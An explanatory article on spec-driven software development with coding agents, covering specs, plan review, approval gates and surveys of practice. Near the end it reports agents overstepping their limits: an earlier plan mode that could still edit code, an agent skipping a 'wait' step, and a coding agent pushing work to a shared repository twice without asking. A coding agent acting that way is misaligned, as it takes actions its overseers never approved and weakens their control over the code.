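# Spec-driven software development with coding agents: reviewing plans and results instead of code

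## From writing code to delegating it

In spec-driven development, an engineer writes down what a program must do before any code exists. This specification, or spec, is usually a plain text file. Since 2025, engineers have increasingly handed specs to coding agents, which are language models that read and edit files, run commands and tests, and work through a programming task in many steps. The agent drafts a plan, the engineer approves it, and the agent carries it out, often while the engineer does something else. It returns a finished change, test results and a written account of the work. Some engineers now judge the change from the test results and the written account, without reading the code.

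### What the agent does

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model combined with a harness, the ordinary program that surrounds the model. The harness is needed because a language model can only produce text. When an engineer types a request, the harness passes it to the model with a list of tools for opening files, searching the project, editing files and running commands. The model's output names one of these tools, for example to open the file that handles customer orders. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the conversation, and the model produces the next step. After reading a few files, the model edits one and runs the tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the error message to the conversation, and the model tries to fix the error in its next edit. The loop normally ends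 when the model produces a closing message without calling another tool.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. The paper used a model to attribute each decision in the transcripts to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). The analysis covers only interactive sessions, in which a person sends prompts. It leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and where people presumably decide less.

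### What reviewers used to read, and why

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, a shared store that records every version. An engineer who wants to change something edits a copy. Software then compares the copy with the original and produces a diff, a list of the lines added, removed or altered. The engineer submits the diff with a short description as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can comment on. Meanwhile, a server runs the test suite, a collection of small programs that each run one piece of the software and compare the result with the expected one. Running the suite automatically on every proposed change is the core of continuous integration (CI). If the tests pass and a reviewer approves, someone merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the main code.

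Before agents, the reviewer's job was to read the diff. The classic account of what this achieved is Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study at Microsoft, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They observed and interviewed 17 developers, sorted 570 review comments by hand, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Among the programmers, 44% said their top reason for review was finding defects, and 39% said it was improving the code in ways that do not affect correctness, such as making it follow the team's conventions. Programmers also wanted to spread knowledge of the code and keep the team aware of changes, so that nobody could alter the product unnoticed.

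Only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were minor logic errors, such as a corner case the author had overlooked. Comments on design errors and security were rare.

Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, concludes from these figures that review was never mostly about bugs. He describes the remaining comments as teaching, sharing context, suggesting better approaches and keeping team norms. (Osmani helps build a tool that writes code and says he is not neutral.) He is right about the bugs but overstates the teaching, since Bacchelli and Bird counted just 12 comments that passed on knowledge. Their evidence for learning comes mainly from the interviews, where all but one of the developers brought it up. That is believable, since a reviewer can learn a good deal from a diff without writing anything. But if the learning comes from reading, a team that stops reading diffs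 will have to get it some other way.

According to Bacchelli and Bird, reviewers found so few serious defects because they often did not understand the change well enough. Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. When the written description was not enough, reviewers often talked to the author in person. Understanding a change is harder when an agent wrote it, because the engineer responsible for it may know the new code no better than an outside reviewer would.

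### One delegated change, from intent to merge

Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants customers to be able to download their past orders as a spreadsheet. At first this is only an intent. The engineer understands all of it but has left much of it unstated.

She then writes the specification, or has the agent draft one and corrects it. It describes the download button, the columns of the downloaded file and the acceptance criteria, which are the conditions the finished software must meet. One criterion might be that the file contains one row per order. At this step she sees every word of the specification, and any colleague who opens it can too.

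The agent next reads the repository and drafts a plan that says which files it will change, in what order, and how it will check the result. The engineer sees a page or two of prose, but not the existing code it refers to unless she looks it up. Work then stops at an approval gate, which the agent may not pass until a person (or in some set-ups a program) agrees. She can send the plan back, and correcting it at this stage takes a sentence or two.

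Once the engineer approves, the agent works in the background. It may repeat its loop a hundred times, and the harness may log every step, but she is busy with something else and typically sees none of it. The agent runs the old tests and writes some new ones, and the CI server runs the tests again. She gets a list of test names, each marked pass or fail. The agent also writes a report of a few paragraphs about what it changed and what it checked.

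All of this arrives in a pull request, and engineers differ on how closely to review it. In *We don't write code anymore*, Quigley describes a team at the software company Sanity whose senior engineers write almost no code by hand. He still inspects the diff, and he has trained his agents to keep pull requests to around 500 lines so that people can review them. He thinks the process has failed if a pull request reaches 10,000 lines, because nobody reviews that much code properly. Osmani no longer thinks that a person must read every line. In the practice he describes, nearly every change gets an automated review, and the person who approves the merge decides how closely to look. An engineer reviewing a pull request may therefore see the full diff or only a summary and a list of passed checks.

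After the merge, she sees only how the program behaves, through error logs, usage figures and complaints. Quigley keeps an agent running at this stage too, to watch for problems in what it built.

Autocomplete and "vibe coding", two older ways of using a language model, differ from spec-driven development in what the person reads. With autocomplete, the model proposes the next few lines while the programmer types. She sees each suggestion before accepting it, and her intent stays in her head. In vibe coding, she describes what she wants in a chat, tries the result, and asks for changes until it seems to work. Ververs and colleagues describe this as giving the agent full authority over the code and its internal design. An engineer who delegates from a spec may read just as little code as a vibe coder. But the vibe coder's intent is scattered through a chat session, while a spec at least gives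 a colleague, or the same person a month later, a text to compare the program with.

Programmers who want to understand the output line by line have a reason to delegate less. In *Read Less, Steer More*, ezyang calls vibe coding a trap for them and advises them to treat the agent as a very fast typist and direct it closely. He points out that nobody complains about reading code they have just written, and close steering brings back some of that familiarity. It also requires the programmer's continuous attention, which background work is supposed to save.

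### How much code agents write, and who decides

The best-known figures come from the companies that sell the models. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (Fortune, 2024). In April 2026 he put the share at about 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn. Singh, in *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says*, quotes him as describing this code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* paraphrased this as code that human developers had reviewed, which is a stronger claim because an engineer can approve a change after reading very little of it.

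Anthropic's numbers are higher and are counted differently. In January 2026, a spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The 80% covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have also cited 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code.

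These percentages are not directly comparable because they don't all measure the same thing. Even Google's series may mix different activities. Coding agents became mainstream only in 2025, so most of the quarter of code that Pichai reported in 2024 was presumably autocomplete, with a programmer looking at each suggestion. In October 2026, Pichai said that the percentage had lost its relevance at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*).

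The shares are lower outside the laboratories, though no one has measured the share for the industry as a whole. Fortune also reported a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, the largest host of public code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

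None of these figures reveals what people still do themselves. For that the most useful source is the survey that Ververs and colleagues ran in August and September 2026. They asked developers who should do each of 19 tasks, on a scale from the human alone to the agent alone. These are some of the answers from the 171 respondents who use coding agents, in percent:

| Task | Only or mainly the human | About equally | Only or mainly the agent |
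|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgment that a change is ready to ship | 86 | 8 | 6 |
| What a task must achieve to be acceptable | 83 | 9 | 8 |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73 | 16 | 11 |
| Developing and criticising ideas in a spec or plan | 54 | 31 | 15 |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36 | 28 | 36 |
| Splitting work into chunks that a human can review | 27 | 30 | 43 |
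| Implementing and checking with tests and similar tools | 15 | 19 | 66 |

The researchers stress that their sample is not representative. They recruited through LinkedIn groups and their own contacts, and 63% of those who named a country work in Germany. They also asked who *should* do each task, so the answers record preferences, which may be more clear-cut than practice. Still, the order of the tasks was much the same among developers who do not use agents, though they wanted humans to do more of nearly every task. Both groups agreed overwhelmingly that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes.

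Most of these developers want to decide for themselves whether to ship, but they are evenly split on whether the human or the agent should do most of the reviewing. Many of them would therefore make that decision based on a review done mostly by an agent.

Developers who use agents say they are more willing to delegate when they expect errors to be easy to see. Ververs and colleagues described two ways of working. In one, the developer and the agent divide the work cleanly, and the developer judges the result. In the other, they collaborate continuously, which takes attention but gives the developer a good understanding of the code. For a familiar task where success is easy to see, 34% of the agent users leaned towards collaboration, compared with 78% for an unfamiliar task where mistakes would not be obvious.

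The workflow therefore depends on which errors people can see in what they read. In the online shop example, if the spec never mentions cancelled orders, a careful reader can notice the gap. If the plan has the server load a customer's entire order history into memory at once, an engineer who knows how long those histories get can object at the approval gate. But suppose the agent doesn't check that an order belongs to the customer requesting it. Anyone could then download a stranger's purchases by changing a number in the web address. The spec and the plan may both be sound, the tests will pass if none of them covers a request from the wrong customer, and the report will describe a working download. The error is visible only in the diff, as a missing line. How safely engineers can skip reading the diff depends on how many errors are like this one and whether another check would catch them.

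## What a specification contains and how it is written

In the online shop example, the agent left out the check that customers can download only their own orders, and only the diff showed the omission. A better spec could have exposed it. GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project*, a guide to the company's toolkit for spec-driven development, uses nearly the same feature as its sample request. The engineer asks for a spreadsheet export on an orders page and adds that it must contain only the rows visible to the signed-in user. With that sentence in the spec, the agent doesn't have to guess what the engineer wants, and a missing check violates a written requirement that someone can write a test for.

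Spec-driven tools mainly serve to get such sentences written before the agent starts. They differ in the files they produce and what happens to those files later.

### Four tools and their files

Spec Kit consists of templates and commands that an engineer installs in a repository and uses through the coding agent of her choice. She starts with a constitution, a file of rules for the whole project. One of GitHub's sample rules requires a rollback plan for every database migration. For each change, she types a command with a short description, and the agent expands the description into a file called spec.md. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, the post that introduced the toolkit, reserves this file for what users will do and what counts as success. Technology and architecture belong in the plan, which the agent drafts next and then splits into tasks small enough to implement and test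 separately. The engineer can use other commands to have the agent question her about unclear points, compare the documents with each other, and look for gaps after implementation.

GitHub tells developers to validate each phase fully before moving on. But the only approval gate is that the engineer runs each command herself, and she can run the next command without reading the previous file.

Kiro, Amazon's programming environment, produces three files for every spec. According to Kiro's documentation, requirements.md contains user stories and acceptance criteria, design.md describes the architecture, and tasks.md lists the implementation steps. The engineer normally approves each file before the agent writes the next. If she already has an architecture in mind, she can start from the design and have the agent derive requirements that fit it. For a bug, the first file instead describes the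 current behaviour, the expected behaviour and the behaviour that must not change. With a shortcut called Quick Spec, the agent asks its questions at the start and then writes all three files without stopping. Kiro's *Feature Specs* recommends it for well-understood features where the user trusts the output. The resulting files look like any others, so a colleague who opens them later may not know that nobody approved them.

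Fission AI's OpenSpec separates lasting specs from specs for a single change. As Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues explain in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), the repository holds one capability spec for each feature, which describes what the software should currently do. To change the software, an engineer writes a separate change spec and puts the design in another file. When the change is complete, OpenSpec merges the change spec into the capability specs it affects and archives the original. It requires no approval at any stage.

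Tessl goes furthest in replacing code with specs. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) describes trying it in September 2025, when it was in private beta. Each spec corresponded to one code file. The engineer edited the spec and ran a command to regenerate the code, which had a comment at the top telling people not to edit it. Tessl could also draft a spec from an existing code file.

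### One requirement and what it leaves open

Kiro writes its requirements in EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. The basic pattern is "WHEN [event] THE SYSTEM SHALL [behaviour]". Suppose a bank has an internal console on which support staff can reverse fees charged to customers, and reversals above 100 dollars need a supervisor. An EARS version might be:

> WHEN a support employee submits a fee reversal above 100 dollars THE SYSTEM SHALL hold the reversal until a supervisor approves it.

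Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* describes requirements in this form as unambiguous and easy to turn into test cases. This one is easy to test, because a program can submit a reversal of 150 dollars and check that no money moves until a supervisor approves. But an implementation can pass that test and still do things the bank would not accept.

Under a literal reading of the criterion, a reversal of exactly 100 dollars doesn't need a supervisor. The bank may want that, or its policy may cover reversals of 100 dollars and up, and whoever wrote "above" may not have been thinking about the boundary. A reader can't tell from the sentence whether anyone made a decision. The case will come up, because fees are often round numbers.

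Repeated small reversals are a bigger problem. An employee who reverses 60 dollars twice on the same account has given back 120 dollars without involving a supervisor. The most natural implementation compares each reversal with the limit separately, and it satisfies the criterion. If the bank's rule is meant to stop employees from doing favours for friends, splitting the amount defeats its purpose.

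The criterion also requires an approval but doesn't require a record of it. The agent might store both employees' names and the time, or it might just change a field from "pending" to "approved". The bank may not notice the difference until an auditor asks who approved what.

A second attempt could look like this:

> WHEN a support employee submits a fee reversal that would bring the total reversed on the account over the past 30 days above 100 dollars THE SYSTEM SHALL hold the reversal until a supervisor approves it. A total of exactly 100 dollars needs no approval.
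>
> WHEN the console completes, holds or rejects a fee reversal THE SYSTEM SHALL record the amount, the account, the employee, any supervisor involved and the time.

This wording is better, but after a supervisor has approved one reversal of 150 dollars, it requires approval for every reversal on that account for the next month, even a reversal of one dollar. The bank may or may not want that.

An agent can help find such gaps. Kiro's *Analyze Requirements* describes a check that searches across all the requirements for contradictions, vague terms, unstated assumptions and missing boundary cases. The check takes a few minutes and produces questions with suggested fixes. It might well raise the case of exactly 100 dollars, but the answer depends on the bank's policy, and an engineer in a hurry can choose a suggested fix without asking anyone who knows that policy.

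If nobody catches the gap, it becomes harder to see later. According to an O'Reilly essay, when an agent faithfully implements a flawed spec, the code can look coherent and pass every check. The fee console, for example, would behave exactly as specified while employees split their reversals.

### How long the spec should last

Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, distinguishes three degrees of spec-driven development by what happens to the spec after the first implementation. In *spec-first* work, the engineer writes a spec for the current task and may then discard it. In *spec-anchored* work, she keeps the spec and edits it whenever the feature changes. If the bank raises its limit to 150 dollars, she changes the number in the spec and the agent updates the code. In *spec-as-source* work, people edit only the spec, never the code.

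All the approaches she found were spec-first, but few clearly went further. She classed Kiro and Spec Kit as only spec-first. GitHub talked of living specifications, but Spec Kit created a new branch, or working copy of the code, for every spec, which suggested to her that a spec lasts only as long as one change request. Only Tessl explicitly aimed to be spec-anchored, and it was experimenting with spec-as-source.

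The tools have changed since. Agarwal and colleagues now describe Kiro as keeping one living spec per feature. GitHub lets teams freeze each spec as a historical record, maintain it and regenerate the plan and tasks from it, or update it with discoveries made in the code. In Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Spec Kit Takes Off as Antidote to Piecemeal Vibe Coding* (2026), Riem, the toolkit's lead maintainer, says the spec is "always the source of truth" when teams regenerate plans and tasks. This is weaker than spec-as-source because people can still edit the code directly.

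Böckeler's objections came from trying the tools. She asked Kiro to fix a small bug and got four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. For a medium-sized feature, Spec Kit produced so many repetitive files that she thought she could have built the feature in the same time, and with more control, using ordinary AI assistance. "I'd rather review code than all these markdown files," she wrote. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to review specs instead of diffs, because reading a spec saves effort only if it is shorter or clearer than the code.

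She also doubted that the documents gave her much control. While planning her feature, the agent wrote notes on the existing code, but later treated its descriptions of existing classes as new requirements and generated the classes again. In other cases it went much too far in following a rule in the constitution. She also often couldn't tell which details belonged in the functional spec and which in the technical plan.

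These are one experienced engineer's impressions of early versions, and she never finished the feature she was building with Spec Kit. Kiro's bugfix specs and Quick Spec now offer a lighter process for some of the work she found overloaded. She often writes a spec first herself, so she objects more to elaborate workflows than to specs. But a year later, a much larger study found many of the same complaints.

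### What practitioners write and read

Between May and September 2026, Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released a spec tool. They also sorted 154 Reddit posts and comments by theme and found that 99 concerned spec-driven practice. Finally, they built SpecMine, a public corpus of 470,795 files from 73,030 repositories, by searching GitHub for spec files. Developers added 92% of these files in 2026.

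A corpus like this contains a lot of homework, copied templates and abandoned experiments. The researchers therefore analysed only repositories with a recognisable spec tool, an open-source licence, at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and at least ten commits (saved changes) to specs. This filtering and a separate search for Kiro's files yielded 266 repositories with 36,890 specs.

Tool makers and tool users disagreed about what belongs in a spec. Six of the eight makers kept implementation detail out. Eleven of the 13 users included it, either routinely or when they thought the task required it. One team spelled out the implementation where it expected the agent to do badly. Another user included the error codes of an interface that the agent had to connect to.

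The evidence from the repositories supports the users' view. The researchers had a language model label 1,000 specs and estimated that 77.6% contain implementation detail, including specs with only a line or two of it. In 58.2%, the detail fills a section or more. The model had to support every label with a quotation, and nearly all the quotations matched the text. The model therefore rarely made up evidence, but it could still have mislabelled a passage.

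Detail may help the agent, but it has a cost that none of the interviewees mentioned. Of the specs with implementation detail, 75% name things like classes, file paths or library versions. These change whenever someone reorganises the code, even if the software behaves exactly as before. The spec is then out of date although the requirement hasn't changed. The study's figures for the main tools are:

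| Type of spec | Median length in words | A section or more of implementation detail | Only one recorded commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSpec, capability spec | 527 | 75% | 47% |
| OpenSpec, open change | 334 | 55% | 84% |
| OpenSpec, archived change | 292 | 40% | 95% |
| Spec Kit | 1,286 | 88% | 74% |
| Kiro | 877 | 75% | 74% |

OpenSpec's capability specs are the ones meant to last, yet they contain substantial implementation detail nearly twice as often as the archived changes do. The Kiro row is based on only 13 repositories.

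Nearly all the interviewees described what they wanted, had agents draft the specs, and then reviewed the result. But only three of the 13 tool users read their specs in full. Six read parts or skimmed, and four left the review mainly to other agents. Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where several people reviewed specs together.

Few people write or comment on specs in the repositories either. Of the spec files with a recorded history, 98.3% have a single author. In 63% of the repositories, only one person has ever written or edited a spec. Bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 inline comments on specs, and 210 of the 266 repositories have no such comments.

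People can read a spec without commenting on it or discuss it in a meeting, so these numbers don't show that nobody reads specs. The 98.3% may also be too high, because the histories the researchers retrieved omit commits made before a file was moved, and OpenSpec moves every finished change to its archive. Archived changes make up about half the sample, so the count probably omits some earlier authors. The 63% figure is less affected because it covers all the specs in a repository.

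One tool maker argued that people can read just the problem statement, the key decisions and the acceptance criteria, and treat the rest as context for the agent. This works if those parts contain every real decision. If the agent put the 30-day period for fee reversals in a section on data storage, someone who read only those parts would miss it.

The interviews offer some support for concentrating on the criteria. Eleven participants set or checked the acceptance criteria themselves, or defined or reviewed the tests. Only two of them described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. Agarwal and colleagues note that they can't show these practices prevented defects. The eleven may have had software that was easier to check, or may have been overconfident.

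### What it costs, and what people get for it

Most practitioners skipped specs for small tasks, bugs and one-off scripts, and one interviewee said there was no time for the whole process when a live system needed an urgent fix. An estimated 82% of the specs in the repositories describe new features.

One team reported on Reddit that spec-driven work took about twice as long as direct prompting and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge. An interviewee complained that planning consumed 80% of his tokens. These are individual reports, but 14 of the 21 interviewees raised token or model costs. They hoped for less rework later, though some doubted that the total time fell, since someone still had to verify the code.

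Tool makers and users also disagreed about whether specs reduce mental effort. Some makers said that reading a concise spec had replaced the harder work of reviewing code, while several users said that long, agent-written specs had added to their work. Both can be true if the makers' specs are shorter, but the makers' accounts may also be biased because they have a product to promote.

Most interviewees thought specs made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from the improvement in the models over the same period. Showing that specs reduce defects would take better evidence than their impressions. Some also valued the drafting itself, because reading the agent's draft made them notice decisions they hadn't yet made. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the advantage over vibe coding may come from this, and less from the agent having a document to follow. They propose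 an experiment in which developers write a spec that the agent never sees, so that any improvement in the results would come from the planning.

The study is good evidence that these practices exist among committed users, but much weaker evidence of how common they are elsewhere. The interviewees volunteered and are probably keener on specs than most developers. OpenSpec accounts for 78.4% of the repository files, and the histories cover less than a year. One researcher did the first qualitative coding of each interview and Reddit post, and the team didn't measure how well independent coders agreed.

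### Drift and decay

Agarwal and colleagues name two ways a spec and its code can disagree. *Implementation drift* happens when the agent departs from the spec while implementing it. For example, if the fee spec sets the limit at 100 dollars and the agent builds a console with a limit of 150, the code is wrong. *Spec decay* happens when the code changes later and the spec stays the same. Suppose the agent builds the console correctly, and a year later the bank raises its limit to 150 dollars. If an engineer changes the code in a hurry and forgets to update the spec, the spec is wrong.

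In both cases, the spec has 100 and the code has 150. A test or a review agent that compares the two can report the mismatch but can't tell which number the bank wants. An agent that treats the spec as correct might change the code back to 100 dollars even if the bank wants 150.

Reddit posters who saw drift blamed the model or their own instructions, so they wrote unstated conventions into instruction files. Interviewees who saw decay wrote less into their specs or linked them together, so that a change to one would lead them to the others. Links are important because a small change can affect behaviour described in several specs. If the bank later adds a mobile app through which staff can reverse fees, the app's spec may leave out the supervisor rule in the console's spec.

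The tools mainly address drift. For instance, OpenSpec has a command that checks the implementation against the change spec. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't determine whether any tool checks for decay after the work is complete. Some interviewees had built their own checks, such as scheduled reviews by an agent, but these were costly and unreliable. One maker's verification command worked about half the time.

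One way to limit how much of a specification goes out of date is to keep less of it. The O'Reilly essay recommends deleting the detailed build plan once the code and tests exist, and keeping what is hard to express in code, such as business reasons and safety constraints. Otherwise, an agent may find an old plan next to newer code and try to follow both. For the fee console, this would mean deleting the list of files to edit but keeping the supervisor rule and the reason for it.

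### Old costs and new ones

Software engineers have tried to write specifications before code for about five decades, starting with the waterfall model, in which each stage finishes before the next begins. Agarwal and colleagues report that specs often took a lot of work to write and went out of date, and that it was hard to trace a requirement to the code that satisfied it.

Model-driven development was meant to solve the last two by generating the code. Böckeler worked on several such projects early in her career. Her teams described an application in diagrams or a small custom language, and a generator they had built turned the description into code. She writes that the approach never became widely used for business software because it was at an awkward level of abstraction and added too much overhead.

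Language models remove some of that overhead, since nobody has to design a special language or build a generator. But the old generators produced the same code from the same model every time, and tools could use the formal structure to help authors write complete and consistent specs. Böckeler got different results when she generated code from one Tessl spec several times, and she made the spec more and more specific to get repeatable code. She worries that spec-as-source could combine the inflexibility of model-driven development with the unpredictability of language models. An agent can turn a spec into a working program, but the spec doesn't determine which program, so GitHub's claim that AI "makes specifications executable" needs some qualification.

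Edsger Dijkstra made a more basic objection in the late 1970s, in a short note titled *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He argued that formal notation helps the writer because it rules out many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. In the fee criterion, for example, a programmer comparing an amount with 100 has to choose between "greater than" and "greater than or equal to" and may notice the boundary while choosing, whereas someone writing in English can put "above" without noticing it. EARS fixes the order of the sentence but leaves the choice of words to the writer. A fully formal specification would be more precise, but it takes far more work to write.

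The program itself is still in formal notation even when the spec is not, so someone or something must settle the spec's ambiguities. A coding agent does this as it writes the program, in code that the engineer may never read.

*A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) addresses the messiness of real projects, in which people discover what they want as they build. As Agarwal and colleagues summarise the paper, the documentation should still present the system as if its designers had proceeded rationally, stay current, and record which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. OpenSpec's capability specs resemble this tidy account, and its archive is closer to the real history. But most archived changes are agent-drafted descriptions of what changed, with little on why. An engineer who wonders whether the bank ever considered a limit per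 employee instead of per account would probably find no answer there.

Drafting has clearly become easier. An agent can write in minutes what once took an analyst days, and it can redraft the plan when a requirement changes. But tracing requirements to code may even get harder, because teams now produce specs faster. Keeping the specs current still takes work, and the person who does it often isn't the one who benefits. Easier drafting can also create more to read, as Böckeler found with her 16 criteria for one small bug. Someone also still has to ask the bank whether two reversals of 60 dollars count as one of 120.

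## What a person can and cannot check in a plan

For an engineer who doesn't intend to read the diff, the plan is the last chance to correct the agent before it writes code. Several widely used coding agents have a plan mode for this purpose, in which the agent studies the repository and proposes changes but doesn't edit the code until someone approves the plan.

### Before approval

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can read files and run commands to explore the project. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it cannot edit the source until the engineer approves the plan, unless the terminal session allows it to bypass permissions. The blog post *What is plan mode* (2025) describes an earlier version in which the editing tools remained available and the harness repeatedly reminded the model that it was in read-only mode. Those reminders made edits less likely but could not rule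 them out. xAI's *Plan mode* also describes a block, under which the agent can edit only the plan file before approval.

The plan is an ordinary text file, so the engineer can change anything in it. In Claude Code she can open it in a text editor, and in xAI's tool she can comment on individual lines and send the plan back. Smith explains in *Plan mode* that users of Cursor, a programming environment with a built-in agent, can add or remove steps.

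When an engineer approves a plan in Claude Code, she also sets how closely she will supervise the work. The first option usually starts auto mode, in which the agent edits files without asking her and a second model screens its actions. Another option lets her approve each edit. Shift+Tab normally switches modes, but at the approval prompt it approves the plan, so a recorded approval is weak evidence that anyone read the plan.

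Some agents go ahead if the user doesn't respond. Jules, Google's background agent, shows its steps and assumptions and waits, but Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* notes that a timer eventually approves the plan if the user navigates away. Devin, another background agent, gives users thirty seconds by default, according to Cognition's documentation. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* describes a different rule, under which Devin waits only when it is unsure of its plan. This rule interrupts users less often, but it lets through plans in which Devin has confidently misread the request, and those are the plans a person most needs to see.

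Google added a second agent to Jules that criticises and revises any plan no person will approve, before Jules runs any code. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. If the vendor's figure is right, some failures start in the plan, but the great majority remain after the extra review.

An approval gate must also be outside the plan. In AndrewCurioso's Cursor forum thread, *Plans not being executed faithfully in auto mode*, someone replied that a "wait" step in an approved plan won't make the agent pause, because it tries to finish every step in one pass.

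### What the plan contains

Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineering teams, includes a sample plan for a web portal where customers can look up the status of their claims. The plan names three files and gives three steps: add an endpoint (the address from which the page fetches its data) "behind existing auth", build the panel that displays the status, and link it from the portal's menu. It lists one risk, which is that an older system accepts only 50 requests per second, so the panel must cache (keep copies of) recent answers. As proof that the change works, the plan names a test file covering four claim states and a screenshot that should match the approved design.

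An engineer who knows the project can check much of this. She can tell whether a file is missing from the list and whether the limit is really 50. The lesson advises her to ask what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which alternatives the agent rejected. She then saves the approved plan in the repository so that a later reviewer can compare the diff with it.

She can't assume that everything in the plan exists, because a model can write a polished plan that refers to imaginary files or functions. Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes how a team at Salesforce handles this. In the team's four-phase workflow, agents write a spec, then a plan, then the tests and code, and finally a group of agents reviews the result. Each phase has a gate that the work must pass. At the planning stage, the agent must cite evidence from the repository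 for each step, such as the existing component it will extend. A separate "Skeptic Agent" then looks for imagined dependencies and vague steps.

In the first version of the workflow, agents sent nearly every open question to a person, including which command ran the tests. Most of the answers were already in the repository. The team therefore separated *lookups*, which an agent can settle with evidence, from *judgments*, which need a human decision. It tried this on a control that lets users disconnect a property from a data field. Only one question reached a person, which was whether the system should clear the whole value or keep any fixed part of it when a user removes the connection. The team chose to clear everything. That choice contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft spec, so the workflow corrected the criteria and tests before implementation continued.

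The gate worked well here because it let a person make a product decision while changing course still only meant editing text. But it depends on the agent recognising that a question needs judgment. If the agent treats an old convention in the code as the answer, nobody will know there was a question. Pandey's evidence is also thin, since it consists of this feature and a second task that needed no human intervention. He also concedes that grounding a plan in the repository doesn't guarantee that the implementation will follow it.

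### The argument for reviewing plans instead of diffs

In *How to Kill the Code Review*, Ankit Jain argues that people should stop reading code altogether because agents now produce more than anyone can read. He wants people to review specs, plans, constraints and acceptance criteria instead. He thinks human judgment is most valuable before any code is written, when the team can ask whether it is solving the right problem. Jain runs a company that sells infrastructure to teams working with AI. His editor at Latent Space, which published the essay, had just released an AI review tool and added that he was "not there yet".

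This argument assumes that a wrong goal is easiest to correct before the agent generates code. Changing finished code takes another run and, if anyone reads the code, another review. But agents have made late corrections easier too. Cursor's *Plan Mode* advises users who dislike a result to revert it, make the plan more specific and run it again, which is often faster than correcting the agent in further prompts. Ankit himself recommends having three agents attempt the same task and picking the best result, which makes sense only if code is easy enough to produce that the other two attempts can be thrown away. He gives no data on how much work early and late corrections take.

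Catching a mistake in the plan probably helps most when the mistake would otherwise reach customers or alter stored data, because reverting the code doesn't undo the damage. But someone has to recognise the mistake from the written description. An engineer might approve the plan for the claims panel and realise only when she tries the panel that customers wanted to know when their money would arrive.

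The other premise, that a plan is shorter than a diff, usually holds, but partly because the plan leaves out decisions that the agent will make while coding. Under the lesson's standard, engineers should keep revising a plan until someone who has never seen the conversation could implement the change from the plan alone. Anthropic's sample plan, at about 60 words, falls well short of that. It doesn't name the four claim states or limit how long the panel may keep a cached answer. It also doesn't specify whether the "existing auth" checks that a claim belongs to the customer asking for it, or only that the customer has signed in.

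The sample is presumably abridged, and the spec may answer some of these questions. But each answer added to the plan makes it longer, and a complete plan could approach the length of the code. One reader of Ankit's essay similarly objected that believers in spec-driven development underestimate how hard it is to write a full spec compared with writing the code.

Even if both premises hold, reviewing the plan can replace reading the diff only if the code follows the plan. Ankit writes that language models frequently deviate from instructions, and he wants further checks, such as tests derived from the spec, narrow permissions and a second agent that verifies the first one's work. His case for not reading code depends on those checks as well as on plan review.

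### Which errors a plan can show

Errors in the finished software can be sorted by where they began. These invented examples use the claims portal:

| Origin | Example | Visible in the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong intent | The panel shows the state of a claim, but customers want a payment date | Yes, to someone who knows the customers |
| Gap in the spec | Nobody decided what to show for a disputed claim | Yes, if the reader thinks of the case |
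| Faulty implementation | The cache doesn't separate customers, so one customer sees another's claim | No |
| Unrequested action | The agent uploads unfinished code to the shared repository | No, unless the plan lists it as a step |

A poor technical choice in the plan counts as a gap in the spec, because the spec left the choice open and the agent chose badly. An engineer may be able to spot that choice in the plan. But she can't find the cache error there, because the plan only includes the decision to cache and the agent hasn't made the mistake yet.

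One developer's account on Tech Trenches shows errors of both kinds in the same project. Review agents found 12 problems in the plan for redesigning a chat interface, including a width change that would have affected every user. They found another 12 in the diff after the coding agent implemented the plan. For another feature, two rounds of review removed 18 problems from the plan, but the model then wrote code that let any user write to any chat by changing an identifier in the request. A review agent caught that error by reading the code. During the same session, the coding agent pushed its work to the shared repository twice without asking. The counts come from one developer and mix trivial problems with serious ones, so the even split on the redesign may be a coincidence.

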